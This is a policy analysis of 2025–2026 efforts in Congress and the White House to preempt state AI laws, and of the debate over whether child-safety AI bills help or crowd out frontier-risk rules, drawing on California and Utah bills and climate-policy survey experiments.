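The first attempt in Congress to override state AI laws included no federal rule to replace them. In May 2025, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee put a ten-year ban on enforcing those laws into the year's budget bill, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it. Republican leaders tried again in November through the defense bill and failed, and in December President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. Child-safety advocates were among the strongest opponents of these efforts, and supporters of preemption responded by promising to spare state child safety laws. They did not make the same promise about state laws on catastrophic risk in any text they published in 2025.

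### The House's ten-year ban

Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the committee, proposed the ban. His first text barred states and local governments from enforcing any law that regulated AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems", according to Nextgov's *House budget bill would put 10-year pause on state AI regulation* (2025). The last term covered any process based on statistics or data analysis that produces a score to influence a human decision, so a bank's credit scoring formula would have qualified.

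Before the floor vote, Republicans limited the ban to AI that had entered interstate commerce and exempted state laws with criminal penalties. A committee spokesperson told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the changes followed talks with consumer protection groups and dealt with enforcing laws on child sexual abuse material. Child protection was therefore a reason for the first exception. The exception would not have protected a law like California's SB 53, which relies on civil penalties.

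The House text also exempted laws that made AI easier to deploy, and it had a passage about general laws that treat AI like any other software. Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025) includes the full text, which joins these conditions with an "and". Read literally, a state law had to both promote AI and treat it like other software to be exempt. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who supported the ban, said states could still enforce consumer protection laws that did not target AI. He may have been right, since a general law against fraud does not obviously regulate AI, but the exception did not guarantee that states could enforce such laws.

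The House passed the budget bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214, after its Rules Committee rejected an attempt by Representative Luz Rivas to remove the ban. The ban was on page 277 of the 1,038-page bill, and taxes and spending got far more attention. Guthrie later admitted that he should have discussed the ban more widely with other Republicans.

### The Senate's link to broadband money

The Senate's Byrd rule keeps provisions unrelated to the budget out of reconciliation bills, and waiving it takes 60 votes. Republicans had 53 seats. On 5 June Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, published a version of the provision that looked more like a spending measure. It added $500 million to the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment program (BEAD), which pays for high-speed internet in places that lack it, and required states to pause their AI rules to qualify. A committee aide attributed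 the change to the Byrd rule, according to Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* (2025).

Cruz described the program as optional and said in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Releases Updated Budget Reconciliation Text* that participating states could keep "tech-neutral" laws, such as those on consumer protection. But the Senate version dropped the House bill's criminal exception. In *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a report for the liberal Center for American Progress, Alvarez (2025) pointed out that the Senate version might have preempted a Utah law that extends the definition of child sexual abuse material to AI-generated images.

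A clause about taking money back made it doubtful that the program was really optional. Bullock and Arnold (2025) noted in *The AI Moratorium* that the clause let the Commerce Department withdraw broadband grants, not just the new money, from states that did not comply. A state that accepted a small share of the $500 million and later broke the ban, even by accident, could have lost its share of the program's original $42.45 billion. They also thought companies could probably sue states directly to enforce the ban, as airlines have done under the Airline Deregulation Act. A state would then have had to defend its AI rules against any company that sued, whatever the Commerce Department decided.

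### The compromise that lasted a day

Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had opposed the ban since May. She is a lead sponsor of the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), and her state's ELVIS Act restricts the use of AI to copy a performer's voice. Her vote mattered because four Republicans could remove the ban if all the Democrats voted with them, and Josh Hawley and Ron Johnson had already come out against it.

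On Sunday 29 June, Blackburn and Cruz agreed on a new text. Blackburn said she was pleased that it would exempt state laws protecting "kids, creators, and other vulnerable individuals", according to Axios (2025).

| Version | Length | States covered | State laws spared |
|---|---|---|---|
| House, 22 May | 10 years | All | Laws that promote AI; laws with criminal penalties |
| Senate Commerce Committee, June | 10 years | Those taking new broadband money, and perhaps others | Laws that promote AI; general laws that treat AI like other technology |
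| Blackburn and Cruz, 29 June | 5 years | As in the committee's version | The same, with child online safety, child abuse material and performers' likenesses as named examples, subject to a limit on the burden on AI |

None of the three versions contained a federal rule on frontier AI, such as a duty to publish a safety framework, report incidents or test models.

The limit in the last row undid much of the exception. A state could enforce a child safety law against AI only if the law placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Arnold and Bullock (2025) argued the same evening, in *The AI Moratorium*, that the exception probably failed to protect the laws Blackburn cared about. The ELVIS Act falls almost entirely on AI companies, so its burden on them is disproportionate by design. The placement of a comma also suggested that the limit applied to every law on the list, not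 just the last item.

The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* defended the new text as simply naming a few kinds of general law that the ban would leave alone. On this reading, the text would protect an old law on unfair business practices but offer little to a state worried about AI in particular. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, called the compromise "Section 230 on steroids". She listed examples of AI-specific state bills in the committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*. New York was considering a bill to require chatbots to give out a suicide hotline number when self-harm came up, and Minnesota was considering one to keep minors from using companion chatbots for recreation.

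More than 130 organizations made the same objection in a letter. Blackburn asked Cruz to remove the wording about burdens, he refused, and she abandoned the deal on Monday, according to IAPP. "This provision could allow Big Tech to continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives," she said in a statement quoted by Axios (2025). She added that Congress could not block the states until it had passed preemptive federal laws such as KOSA and an online privacy law. She was therefore open to preemption on those terms, and in 2026 she led talks with the White House on a package of that kind, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported.

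### What the 99 to 1 vote measured

Blackburn and Cantwell offered an amendment to strike the whole provision, and the Senate voted on it after 4 a.m. on Tuesday 1 July. Even Cruz voted for the amendment, and only Thom Tillis, a Republican who opposed the budget bill as a whole, voted against it. The Senate then passed the bill by 51 votes to 50 without the ban, and Trump signed it on 4 July, according to Inside Privacy.

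The lopsided vote makes the ban look less popular than it was, because its remaining supporters had little reason to go on record for it once Blackburn had left the compromise. In *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, Brown and O'Brien (2025) report that Cruz said the compromise would have "passed easily" if she had stayed, and that Trump had called it "a terrific agreement". Jim Steyer, the head of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media and an opponent of the ban, also thought it might have survived a few hours earlier. Alvarez, another opponent, blames its defeat on poor drafting and the reconciliation rules, and does not think nearly every senator opposes preemption.

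The child safety exception therefore came close to saving the ban. If Cruz had dropped the disputed wording, he might have kept Blackburn's vote and perhaps passed the ban. California's governor signed SB 53 that September. The ban would have stopped covered states from enforcing such a law until 2030, and the exception for children would not have applied to it. By refusing a weak exception, child-safety advocates left room for a frontier safety law that most of them were not fighting for.

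### The patchwork argument

Supporters of the ban argued that companies could not follow fifty different sets of AI rules. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told Cruz at a hearing in May that it was "very difficult to imagine" how they would do it. Sean Heather of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce told a House subcommittee that Europe would never let each member state regulate AI separately. Obernolte said the ban was meant to help small companies succeed, not to benefit the largest ones. Supporters often cited the more than 1,000 AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2025, and warned that American companies would lose to China if they were slowed down.

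Obernolte also blamed state legislatures for the failure of a federal privacy law the year before, because they felt "a creative ownership" over their own privacy laws. He expected states to resist a national AI law in the same way if they wrote their own rules first. Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, saw the ban as a way to force Congress to act, and apparently wanted it to last only until the end of Trump's term.

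Opponents replied that Congress had nothing to put in place of the state laws. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who is suing a chatbot company over her 14-year-old son's suicide, wrote to senators that the ban would leave AI companies "with no rules and no accountability". Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas led a majority of Republican governors in signing a letter against the ban. Alvarez disputed the patchwork argument, writing that the largest technology companies could easily manage different state laws and that industry had often opposed the federal privacy bills that would have given it a single standard. She also contrasted the ban with the 1998 moratorium on internet taxes, which blocked one clearly defined activity and had an end date.

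The China argument has some force, because American companies could lose their lead if rules delay a new model. But a ten-year ban was a strange way to give Congress time, since it would have removed the pressure to write a national law. Young's shorter version would have kept more of that pressure. The best precedent for a shorter ban is the 2003 credit reporting law, which Congress passed because its existing limits on the states were about to expire.

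The patchwork argument is weak for frontier AI. Counting bills overstates the problem, because most bills never become law, and no state had a frontier AI law when the Senate voted. The heaviest duties in the laws that followed apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so there is little reason to worry about small companies. In a December post quoted by StateScoop, Trump complained that a company could not be expected to get "50 Approvals every time they want to do something", but none of the state frontier laws requires approval before a release. They mostly require developers to publish documents and report incidents, and a developer can write one safety framework for every state. Supporters of preemption could fairly answer that later state laws might be stricter and might conflict, but that is a reason to pass a national frontier law, not to block state laws without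 one.

### November: the defense bill and the child safety bills

On 17 November 2025 Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said that Republican leaders wanted to put preemption in the annual defense authorization act. Trump backed him the next day in a post calling for "one Federal Standard" to replace 50 sets of state rules, quoted in Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). In the same week he said the standard should be one that "protects children AND prevents censorship!", according to *Preemption isn't looking any better second time round* in the AI policy newsletter Transformer.

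This time some drafts contained federal rules. Proposals ranged from limited preemption to language mirroring California's new law, SB 53, according to Axios' *Republicans ready new proposal to block state AI laws* (2025). A draft based on SB 53 would have been the first offer in Congress to exchange a frontier safety rule for preemption. It would have changed little for the largest developers, which SB 53 already covered, and depending on its wording it could have stopped other states from adopting stricter rules, such as the audits Illinois made compulsory in 2026. The sponsors never settled on that draft. On 2 December, days before the defense bill was due, the provision's exact wording was still unknown outside the negotiations, according to Adams (2025).

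Meanwhile, the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where the ban had started, scheduled a hearing on 19 child safety bills. People on Capitol Hill widely believed that Republican leaders were offering the bills so that child-safety advocates would stop fighting preemption, according to an opinion piece in the conservative outlet The Daily Signal, which cited Politico Pro. This evidence is secondhand and comes from an opponent of the trade, and committees also hold hearings for ordinary reasons. But the National Association of State Chief Information Officers drew a similar connection in its letter to congressional leaders, NASCIO (2025), which described the preemption effort as "purportedly being advanced in the name of online safety for children".

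The child safety bills were also weaker than the ones advocates had asked for. The House version of KOSA left out the duty of care, the requirement that social media companies take reasonable steps to protect minors from harm. Blackburn said this version would not make companies like Meta put children's safety ahead of profit. The update to the children's privacy law, COPPA, would still have let companies collect data from teenagers aged 13 and over without asking their parents. Accepting the trade would have meant giving up the states' power to regulate AI in return for a children's bill without its main protection. The writer in The Daily Signal was open to narrow preemption in a separate bill, but wanted Congress to vote on the children's bills by themselves.

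The state technology officials objected that Congress would take away protections children already had. They counted 45 states that had criminalized AI-generated or computer-edited child sexual abuse material. They also opposed preempting the states before a federal framework existed. Separately, 280 state lawmakers signed a letter against the plan, according to CIO Dive, and so did 36 attorneys general, according to the National Association of Attorneys General.

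The second attempt was harder than the first because the defense bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, so Republicans had to win over at least seven Democrats. Brian Schatz, a senior Democrat, called the provision a "poison pill". Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, also did not want it in the bill. Must-pass bills attract unrelated measures, but the committees that write them have a strong reason to refuse anything that might stop them from passing. On 2 December Scalise conceded that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption, according to Insurance Journal's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). MeriTalk reported that the final text, released that Sunday, did not include preemption.

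### The December executive order

The White House had prepared another route, a draft executive order that leaked on 19 November. Twenty-two groups, most of them focused on children, wrote to Trump on 5 December asking him not to sign it. Their letter, published in the Institute for Family Studies' *Mr. President, It's Time to Put Kids First in AI Policy* (2025), asked for a strong federal standard on child safety and AI that left states free to deal with future threats. The signatories included conservative family groups, Common Sense Media and Encode AI, which had also campaigned for SB 53.

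Trump signed the order on 11 December. The official text is the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It contains several separate ways of putting pressure on the states:

- The attorney general must set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court, for example for regulating commerce between states.
- The Commerce Department must list the state laws it considers onerous. States with such laws can lose some of their broadband money, and other agencies must consider similar conditions on their grants.
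- The Federal Communications Commission must consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override state ones.
- The Federal Trade Commission must explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs".
- Two White House advisers must draft a law for Congress that would preempt conflicting state laws.

The threat to broadband money revived the method that the Senate had struck in July.

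The last item contains the exception for children. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), the advisers may not propose preempting state laws on child safety, AI computing and data center infrastructure, or how state governments buy and use AI. The list of exceptions ends with "other topics as shall be determined". It does not mention laws on frontier AI or catastrophic risk, though the open-ended entry would have allowed the White House to add them.

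The exception is also narrow. Arroyo's summary for the legal site Lawfare explains that it limits only what the advisers may recommend to Congress. It does not limit the task force or the threats to funding, so the Justice Department could still sue over a state's child safety law. The Center for American Progress concluded that the order broke the administration's promise to exempt such laws. Child-safety groups had at least won a commitment about the future federal law, unlike supporters of frontier safety rules.

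The order had little immediate effect on SB 53, because a president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. SB 53 took effect on schedule three weeks later. The leaked draft had named it and Colorado's law on high-risk AI as examples of the patchwork, according to Mintz's *Federal Preemption in AI Governance* (2025). The signed order criticizes Colorado's law but does not mention SB 53. But it tells the Commerce Department to look for laws that force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, and SB 53 is open to that argument because it is mainly a disclosure law. The Federal Communications Commission's proposed standard also concerns disclosure duties. The proposed federal law was a larger risk, because it could preempt SB 53 while sparing a California law on children and chatbots.

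New York's law became weaker at about the same time. In the week Trump signed the order, Governor Hochul proposed replacing the RAISE Act with the wording of California's SB 53, according to Transformer's *We're in the dumbest timeline*. The order may have encouraged her, but the timing is weak evidence of that because AI companies had been lobbying against the bill for months, and a political fund backing the industry had named its sponsor, Alex Bores, as its first target in November. The final version was close to SB 53 but stayed stricter in a few places.

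## Late 2025 to early 2026: the argument over whether child safety helps or displaces frontier safety

Child-safety groups helped defeat both attempts at preemption in Congress in 2025, which also preserved state frontier laws. But the exceptions offered by supporters of preemption covered child safety and a few other subjects, never catastrophic risk. People who wanted rules on catastrophic risk began to disagree about whether their child-safety allies were helping them. Some expected child safety laws to use up the public pressure for regulation. Others thought lawmakers could extend audits and transparency rules written for children to larger risks. Survey experiments and the bills that California and Utah considered in 2025 and 2026 allow a partial test. Child safety bills did not displace frontier rules in either state, but in Utah they also did not protect frontier rules from opponents.

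### The argument that child safety crowds out frontier rules

In 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had helped him do it. OpenAI responded with parental controls and plans to detect which users were minors. In *AI & Child Safety*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht saw the case as a rare chance to pass broader rules on how chatbots influence people, and warned that a law limited to children would waste that chance.

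Leicht argues that age checks, children's modes and similar measures fail because children lie about their age or wear down their parents. He says restrictions also push users toward worse services, as happened when Louisiana restricted access to pornography. After Britain introduced its Online Safety Act, downloads of VPNs, which hide a user's location, rose sharply. AI companies would still benefit from such a law, because if a child came to harm, they could say that they had followed the rules and that the child or the parents had evaded them. This gives companies a reason to support narrow laws. Leicht thinks each one makes the public less concerned about the wider problem that persuasive chatbots can mislead adults too.

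The claim that age limits "really work nowhere" is too strong, because a limit that some children evade may still protect others. Leicht also offers little evidence that narrow fixes calm the public. Pressure continued after OpenAI's promises. Within months a House committee had scheduled a hearing on 19 child safety bills, and state legislators proposed more chatbot rules in 2026.

Leicht's *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, a second essay from that autumn, is more pessimistic about using child safety as an opening for frontier rules. He argues that labor unions, child-safety groups and frontier safety advocates could unite to defeat the ten-year ban because it threatened the law each group cared about most, but that agreeing on a new law is harder. A child-safety group has no reason to support a bill on catastrophic risk if it can get a simpler one that deals only with chatbots and children.

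Leicht thinks that if frontier safety advocates added a clause or two to a popular bill, such as more power for the federal government's AI testing center, those clauses would not last. Negotiators cut whatever nobody powerful will defend, often in the final days. If the industry offered to stop fighting a child safety bill in exchange for deleting the bill's frontier clause, child safety groups would have to risk their own bill to save somebody else's provision.

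Money makes this more likely. Leading the Future, a super PAC backed by OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and the venture capital firm a16z, started with $100 million and can spend without limit on elections. Leicht accepts that no amount of money will persuade Congress to reject a child safety bill that voters care about. But a super PAC can persuade members to drop clauses that few voters would miss. He also fears that child-safety groups will notice which allies attract this opposition and stop inviting them to meetings.

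The argument depends on frontier safety having too little public support of its own to worry politicians. Polls seem to contradict this. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies for advanced AI, and mandatory safety standards beat every alternative. However, the institute campaigns for such standards, and Leicht's point is about how people vote. They may support a policy in a survey without basing their vote on it. In 2025, voters' strongest worries about AI were jobs and children, and members of Congress who dropped a frontier clause had little reason to expect voters to punish them.

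### Trading frontier rules directly for preemption

Leicht's remedy built on a proposal by Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump administration. In *Be It Enacted*, published in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, Ball argued that states were regulating AI too early and in too many ways, and that existing liability law could already deal with most harm. Existing law left the public uninformed about how companies were managing the most serious risks, so he proposed transparency rules in exchange for three years of preemption.

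The full text is Ball's draft *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, which the Federal Trade Commission would enforce. It would impose two main duties. Companies that had spent at least $1 billion on frontier AI research over three years would have to publish a safety framework that includes the conditions under which they would stop training or releasing a model. Developers of chatbots that are made for children, or that have at least 25 million monthly users and are likely to attract minors, would have to publish a "model spec", a document describing how the model is meant to behave. An annex would cover protections against sexual content and self-harm, age checks, parental controls and any test results relevant to minors.

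In return, for three years states could not place new duties on AI developers concerning algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure or mental health. The ban would cover only rules on how developers build, train, test or release models. States could still regulate the businesses that use or offer AI, and apply general laws such as consumer protection laws.

The draft is unusual among such bundles because its federal duties would be permanent and its preemption temporary. Congress first set end dates for the internet tax ban and the limits on state credit laws, then made both permanent. The draft's preemption would start on the day of enactment, 180 days before the first frameworks are due. The draft is also weaker than SB 53 in at least two ways. It defines a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or serious injuries instead of 50, and it lets each developer describe its own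 commitments on reporting incidents, while SB 53 sets a 15-day deadline. It is unclear whether the ban on "new" state duties would apply to existing laws.

Child-safety groups would have had good reason to oppose the draft. It counts self-harm and compulsive use as mental health topics, so states could not have made developers change how they train a model to protect teenagers. States could still have regulated companies that operate chatbots, but OpenAI is both developer and operator, and its lawyers would have argued over whether a rule applied to it as one or the other. In exchange, companies would have published a description of whatever protections they chose to offer children.

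Leicht agreed with the exchange but thought Ball was offering too little, because California already required safety frameworks. He suggested adding at least light testing before release, or modest rules for frontier companies as a whole instead of for particular models. Under his proposal, the frontier rules would be narrow but strong, and the preemption would cover more subjects than they did. Negotiators would work in private at first, and Congress could deal with child safety in separate bills. Leicht expected AI politics to become more partisan after the November 2026 elections, with both frontier safety advocates and their opponents in industry losing influence. He therefore wanted a deal before then, but Congress did not pass one.

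It is hard to see why AI companies would accept this plan's testing rules to win the consent of frontier safety advocates if those advocates are too weak to protect one clause in a friendly bill. Leicht answers that the companies' position is weakening too, so both sides should settle while they can. But the advocates' consent would not have won the votes of members who cared about children. The ten-year ban failed in the Senate after Marsha Blackburn decided that its exception for children was too weak, and Ball's draft had no such exception. Leicht admits that lawmakers might notice what they were losing and suggests that negotiators could add something for one or two of them, but the deal would then depend on child safety again.

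### The argument that child safety helps

Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks*, published in November 2025, argues that child safety could help frontier safety rather than displace it. The newsletter cites polls in which 90 percent of Americans wanted Congress to put protecting children from AI ahead of growth in the technology sector, and 78 percent of Britons wanted safety checks on AI products before children could use them. Some of the measures child-safety groups want, such as audits, testing before release and more transparency, are ones that people worried about catastrophic risk have requested for years.

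Danny Weiss, the chief advocacy officer of Common Sense Media, compares AI models to car seats, which manufacturers must test before selling. He thinks an audit that looked for whatever harm a product could do would benefit more than just children. Sonia Livingstone, who studies children and the internet at the London School of Economics, argues that chatbots flatter adults as well as teenagers, so a rule against manipulative design would protect both. She also prefers rules on how companies build products to rules on particular harms, because the first kind can cover risks nobody has thought of yet.

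Weiss also thinks the concern for children has changed the debate. He says it "caused safety to become a conversation in AI", when the main subject had been the race with China. This is probably the most persuasive part of the argument, because it does not depend on any particular clause surviving. The Senate's treatment of the ten-year ban supports it. The ban lost its majority there because of worry about children, and SB 53 benefited.

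Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, is glad that lawmakers care about children but fears "a patchwork of different laws targeting different risks in different ways". He would prefer a federal law requiring transparency and audits of frontier companies' safety practices, with risks to children as one part of it. Weiss still supports narrower measures. He calls age assurance, or establishing how old a user is, "the linchpin to most regulatory issues when it comes to kids". Age assurance does not address risks from weapons or loss of control.

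The two kinds of audit also require different testing. Testers can check whether a chatbot encourages self-harm by simulating conversations with a teenager on the public version. Testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon requires specialists, sensitive information and, ideally, access before release. Some of the worst risks come from models that a company keeps for internal use, which children never encounter. A child safety law could still create things that a frontier law needs, such as accredited auditors, an office that receives incident reports and legal protection for employees who speak up, but legislators would have to pass the frontier law separately.

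American protections for children have lasted when they regulated products or data, but they have mostly stayed limited to children. This history gives little reason to expect them to grow into broader rules by themselves. The 2008 toy law created a good system of accredited laboratories, but outside testing is still compulsory only for children's products, and makers of most other consumer goods certify their own. COPPA has protected the data of children under 13 since 2000, and in 2026 Congress was still considering whether to extend it to teenagers.

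### What experiments on climate policy found

Leicht's claim that an easy measure uses up support for a harder one resembles a finding from climate policy. In 2019 researchers published six survey experiments on whether support for a carbon tax would fall if people were also offered a "nudge", a rule that put households on a green electricity plan unless they opted out. The nudge costs consumers almost nothing and does far less for the climate than a tax of $40 per ton of carbon. In the first experiment, 201 people recruited online imagined that they were policymakers. Some could adopt the tax or do nothing, and others could adopt the tax, the nudge, both or neither. Fewer people in the second group chose the tax, even though they could have chosen both.

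| Experiment | Support for the tax alone, or when asked about it first | Support when the nudge was available or came first |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 70% | 55% |
| Tax described as costly | 45% | 26% |
| Same tax, but a nudge about retirement savings | 44% | 44% |
| Order of the questions varied | 61% | 43% |
| Same, with graduates of a public policy school | 76% | 59% |
| Last experiment | 70% | 60% |
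| Last experiment, with a note that the nudge does little | 70% | 72% |

The effect was clearer in some experiments than in others. A larger repeat of the first experiment, with 800 people, found drops of about eight percentage points that could have been due to chance, as could the ten-point drop in the last experiment. But all of the environmental experiments found an effect in the same direction. The nudge remained popular whether or not people had already seen the tax, so they were not just tired of adopting policies.

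The third row matters most for AI. A nudge about retirement did not reduce support for a carbon tax, so the crowding out happened only when people thought the two measures dealt with the same problem. A chatbot law should not reduce support for frontier rules if voters see suicidal teenagers and engineered viruses as separate problems, but it might if they see both as "AI safety". Weiss wants voters to see both that way, because that is how concern for children makes the larger risks easier to discuss. The overlap argument therefore works best when crowding out is most likely.

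The last row suggests a remedy. When the researchers told people that the nudge would have only a small effect, support for the tax recovered and support for the nudge did not fall. Supporters of frontier rules could likewise back a child safety law while being clear that it does not deal with catastrophic risk.

Other experiments have tested bundles directly. Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes (2020) found that combining climate policy with some progressive economic policies raised support for it. Democrats became more favorable and Republicans did not change their minds, according to Marshall, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *Neutral and negative effects of policy bundling on support for decarbonization*, who then ran their own test with 2,521 American adults. A control group rated four climate policies by themselves. The other groups rated each one together with an added measure. The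 researchers scored support from 0, for strong opposition, to 1, for strong support:

| Measure added to the climate policy | Change in average support |
|---|---|
| Economic redistribution, such as higher taxes on the rich | 0.00 |
| Better roads, bridges and railways | −0.01 |
| Social justice measures, such as contracts reserved for minority-owned businesses | −0.05 |
| A pause on new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules | −0.08 |

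No addition raised support. The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The newer one found a pattern for economic policies similar to the 2020 result, but it was too small to be statistically significant, according to UC Santa Barbara's *Climate change policies lose popularity when combined with pausing regulations*.

Of the four additions, the pause on EPA rules is the closest to preemption, since it limits future regulation in exchange for a new policy. Among liberals, average support for the climate policies fell from 0.71 to 0.59 when the pause was added. Among conservatives it rose only from 0.44 to 0.46, which could be chance. Marshall and colleagues suggest that people mind what they dislike in a package more than they value what they like. If the same is true for AI, the trade that Ball and Leicht proposed would lose supporters of regulation without winning over many opponents.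 Child safety resembles roads and bridges more than either of the polarizing additions, so putting it in a frontier bill would probably have little effect on public support.

Two newer surveys on AI did not measure whether offering people a child safety law changes how they feel about a frontier law. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) ran a conjoint experiment in seven countries, asking people to judge proposals whose features varied at random. People generally preferred safety to innovation and public rules to self-regulation. A survey by the nonprofit Fathom found that 90 percent of Americans thought it important to verify that AI products for children are safe before use, according to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026).

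### How far these results apply to Congress

The participants in the climate experiments made hypothetical decisions, mostly in online surveys of about five minutes. The policy school graduates, 54 percent of whom had held jobs that influenced policy, are a better guide to how officials think, and they reacted much as the public did. But participants would have paid the carbon tax themselves, and in the last experiment support also recovered when they were told that the tax could fund cuts in other taxes. Most voters would not notice any cost from frontier rules, so they have less reason to look for an easier substitute.

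Members of Congress also treat bundles differently from survey respondents. In 2016 the Senate stopped a bill to block state labels for genetically modified food, then passed a version that added compulsory federal labels. Senators who disliked preemption accepted it to get the labels, the kind of trade that participants in the 2024 experiment refused to make. A survey respondent can reject a package without losing anything, while a senator knows there may not be another bill for years. The 2004 gun bill is closer to the survey result, since supporters of immunity for the gun industry abandoned the bill after the Senate added the assault weapons ban.

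Child safety bills can crowd out frontier safety bills in Congress without any change in public opinion. Committees have limited time, and leaders who have just passed one AI law can tell supporters of another that Congress has dealt with the subject. The climate experiments cannot measure this effect. State legislatures are a better test because they have voted on both kinds of bill.

### California and Utah

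California passed its frontier law and its child safety laws separately. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. In October he signed a law requiring companion chatbots to respond to users who express suicidal thoughts, and he vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill about children and chatbots. Newsom said AB 1064 was so broad that it might end up as "a total ban" on chatbots for minors, which its sponsors had not intended. The bill's first version would have required a safety audit of AI products, which Weiss thinks could have helped with larger risks, but legislators removed that requirement before the bill reached the governor.

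| Bill | What it dealt with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | Signed, September 2025 |
| California companion-chatbot law | Suicide risk and minors | Signed, October 2025 |
| California AB 1064 | Minors and chatbots, more strictly | Vetoed, October 2025 |
| Utah HB 286 | Catastrophic risk and child safety together | No final House vote, 2026 |
| Utah HB 438 | Companion chatbots | Passed the House; failed in the Senate, March 2026 |

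These results do not support Leicht's fear that child safety would use up the pressure for frontier rules, since California adopted both within weeks. They do not support the overlap argument either. The audit, the provision most useful for frontier safety, disappeared from the children's bill early. Illinois later required outside audits in a law on catastrophic risk, without a child safety audit to build on. If anything, the California bills suggest that a mild child safety bill can crowd out a strict one, because Newsom could veto the strict bill after signing the mild one. But he gave the strict bill's breadth as his reason, and he might have vetoed it even without the mild one.

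Two AI bills are much more likely to compete in Congress, which passes few laws on technology, than in California, where the legislature sends the governor hundreds of bills a year and one AI bill rarely delays another.

In January 2026, Utah Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, introduced a bill covering both child safety and frontier safety, HB 286, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026). It regulates "covered risk", which it defines as "a catastrophic risk or a child safety risk". Its definition of catastrophic risk closely follows California's. A child safety risk is the risk that a company's chatbot will treat a minor in a way that would count as intentionally or recklessly causing death, injury or severe emotional distress if a person did it. This definition covers only chatbots with at least a million monthly users.

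Utah's HB 286 would have required large developers to publish a safety plan, and also a child protection plan if minors were likely to use their chatbots, according to Better Utah, an advocacy group that tracks state bills. Developers would also have had to report incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people were in imminent danger. Violations could have cost $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. The bill shows that one set of duties can cover both child safety and frontier risks without much extra drafting.

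Fiefia used Adam Raine's story to argue for the bill. He told the House that the company had rushed the chatbot's release to beat a competitor and ignored its own safety protocols, as UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) reported. The story suited his purpose because a company that skips its own tests to release a product first could endanger a child or a great many people. A House committee approved the bill unanimously.

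On 12 February the White House called the bill "unfixable" in a one-sentence memo to Utah's Senate majority leader, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026). Officials had already spoken to Fiefia several times without suggesting any changes that would satisfy them, according to a source quoted by Axios. The House's Republican majority leader then moved to set the bill aside, and it never received a final vote.

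The child safety provisions in HB 286 did not protect its frontier rules from a White House memo opposing the bill, even though Trump's December order had told his advisers not to propose preempting state child safety laws. The law firm Mintz (2026) noted the contrast between the memo and the order, and an opinion piece in the Deseret News accused the White House of breaking its word to Republican states. The memo did not violate the order, which limited only what the advisers could propose to Congress. But it showed that a state could lose the benefit of the child safety exception by putting frontier rules in the same bill.

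Utah's House speaker, Mike Schultz, thought the White House had a point about states making rules that affect national security. *As White House blocks Utah AI bill* (Cabrera, 2026) reports his promise that the House would "for sure" go ahead with Fiefia's other bill, HB 438, which covered companion chatbots, and would keep studying HB 286. This looks like the pattern Leicht described, in which lawmakers drop the frontier rules and pass the narrow one for children. However, after passing the House 68 to 1, HB 438 failed in the Senate 12 to 15 on 5 March, according to Better Utah, so Utah ended the session with neither law. HB 438 did not cause HB 286 to fail, because the White House had already intervened and objected to HB 286 itself.

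Events in Utah also went against Leicht's prediction about allies. ParentsRISE!, a group that includes parents whose children died after online harm, wrote to the governor and legislative leaders in support of HB 286 and called it "the bare minimum". The Institute for Family Studies, the conservative group that had published the December letter about children, polled voters on catastrophic harm as well as child safety. More than 70 percent of those in Utah wanted AI companies to face serious liability if their systems badly damaged public infrastructure or helped someone seriously harm people. But neither group had to make the choice Leicht has in mind. The White House did not offer to accept the child protection plans in exchange for deleting the frontier ones, so it is unknown whether the parents would have agreed.

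Tennessee came closer to that choice. Its Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act also combined the two subjects, with safety plans for large developers and child safety plans for large chatbot providers. An analyst told a state advisory council in 2026 that sponsors had narrowed it significantly after a White House review (StateScoop, 2026). That matches Leicht's prediction that opponents will trim a popular bill instead of trying to defeat it, but it supports his larger argument only to the extent that the cuts were to the frontier rules rather than the child safety rules.

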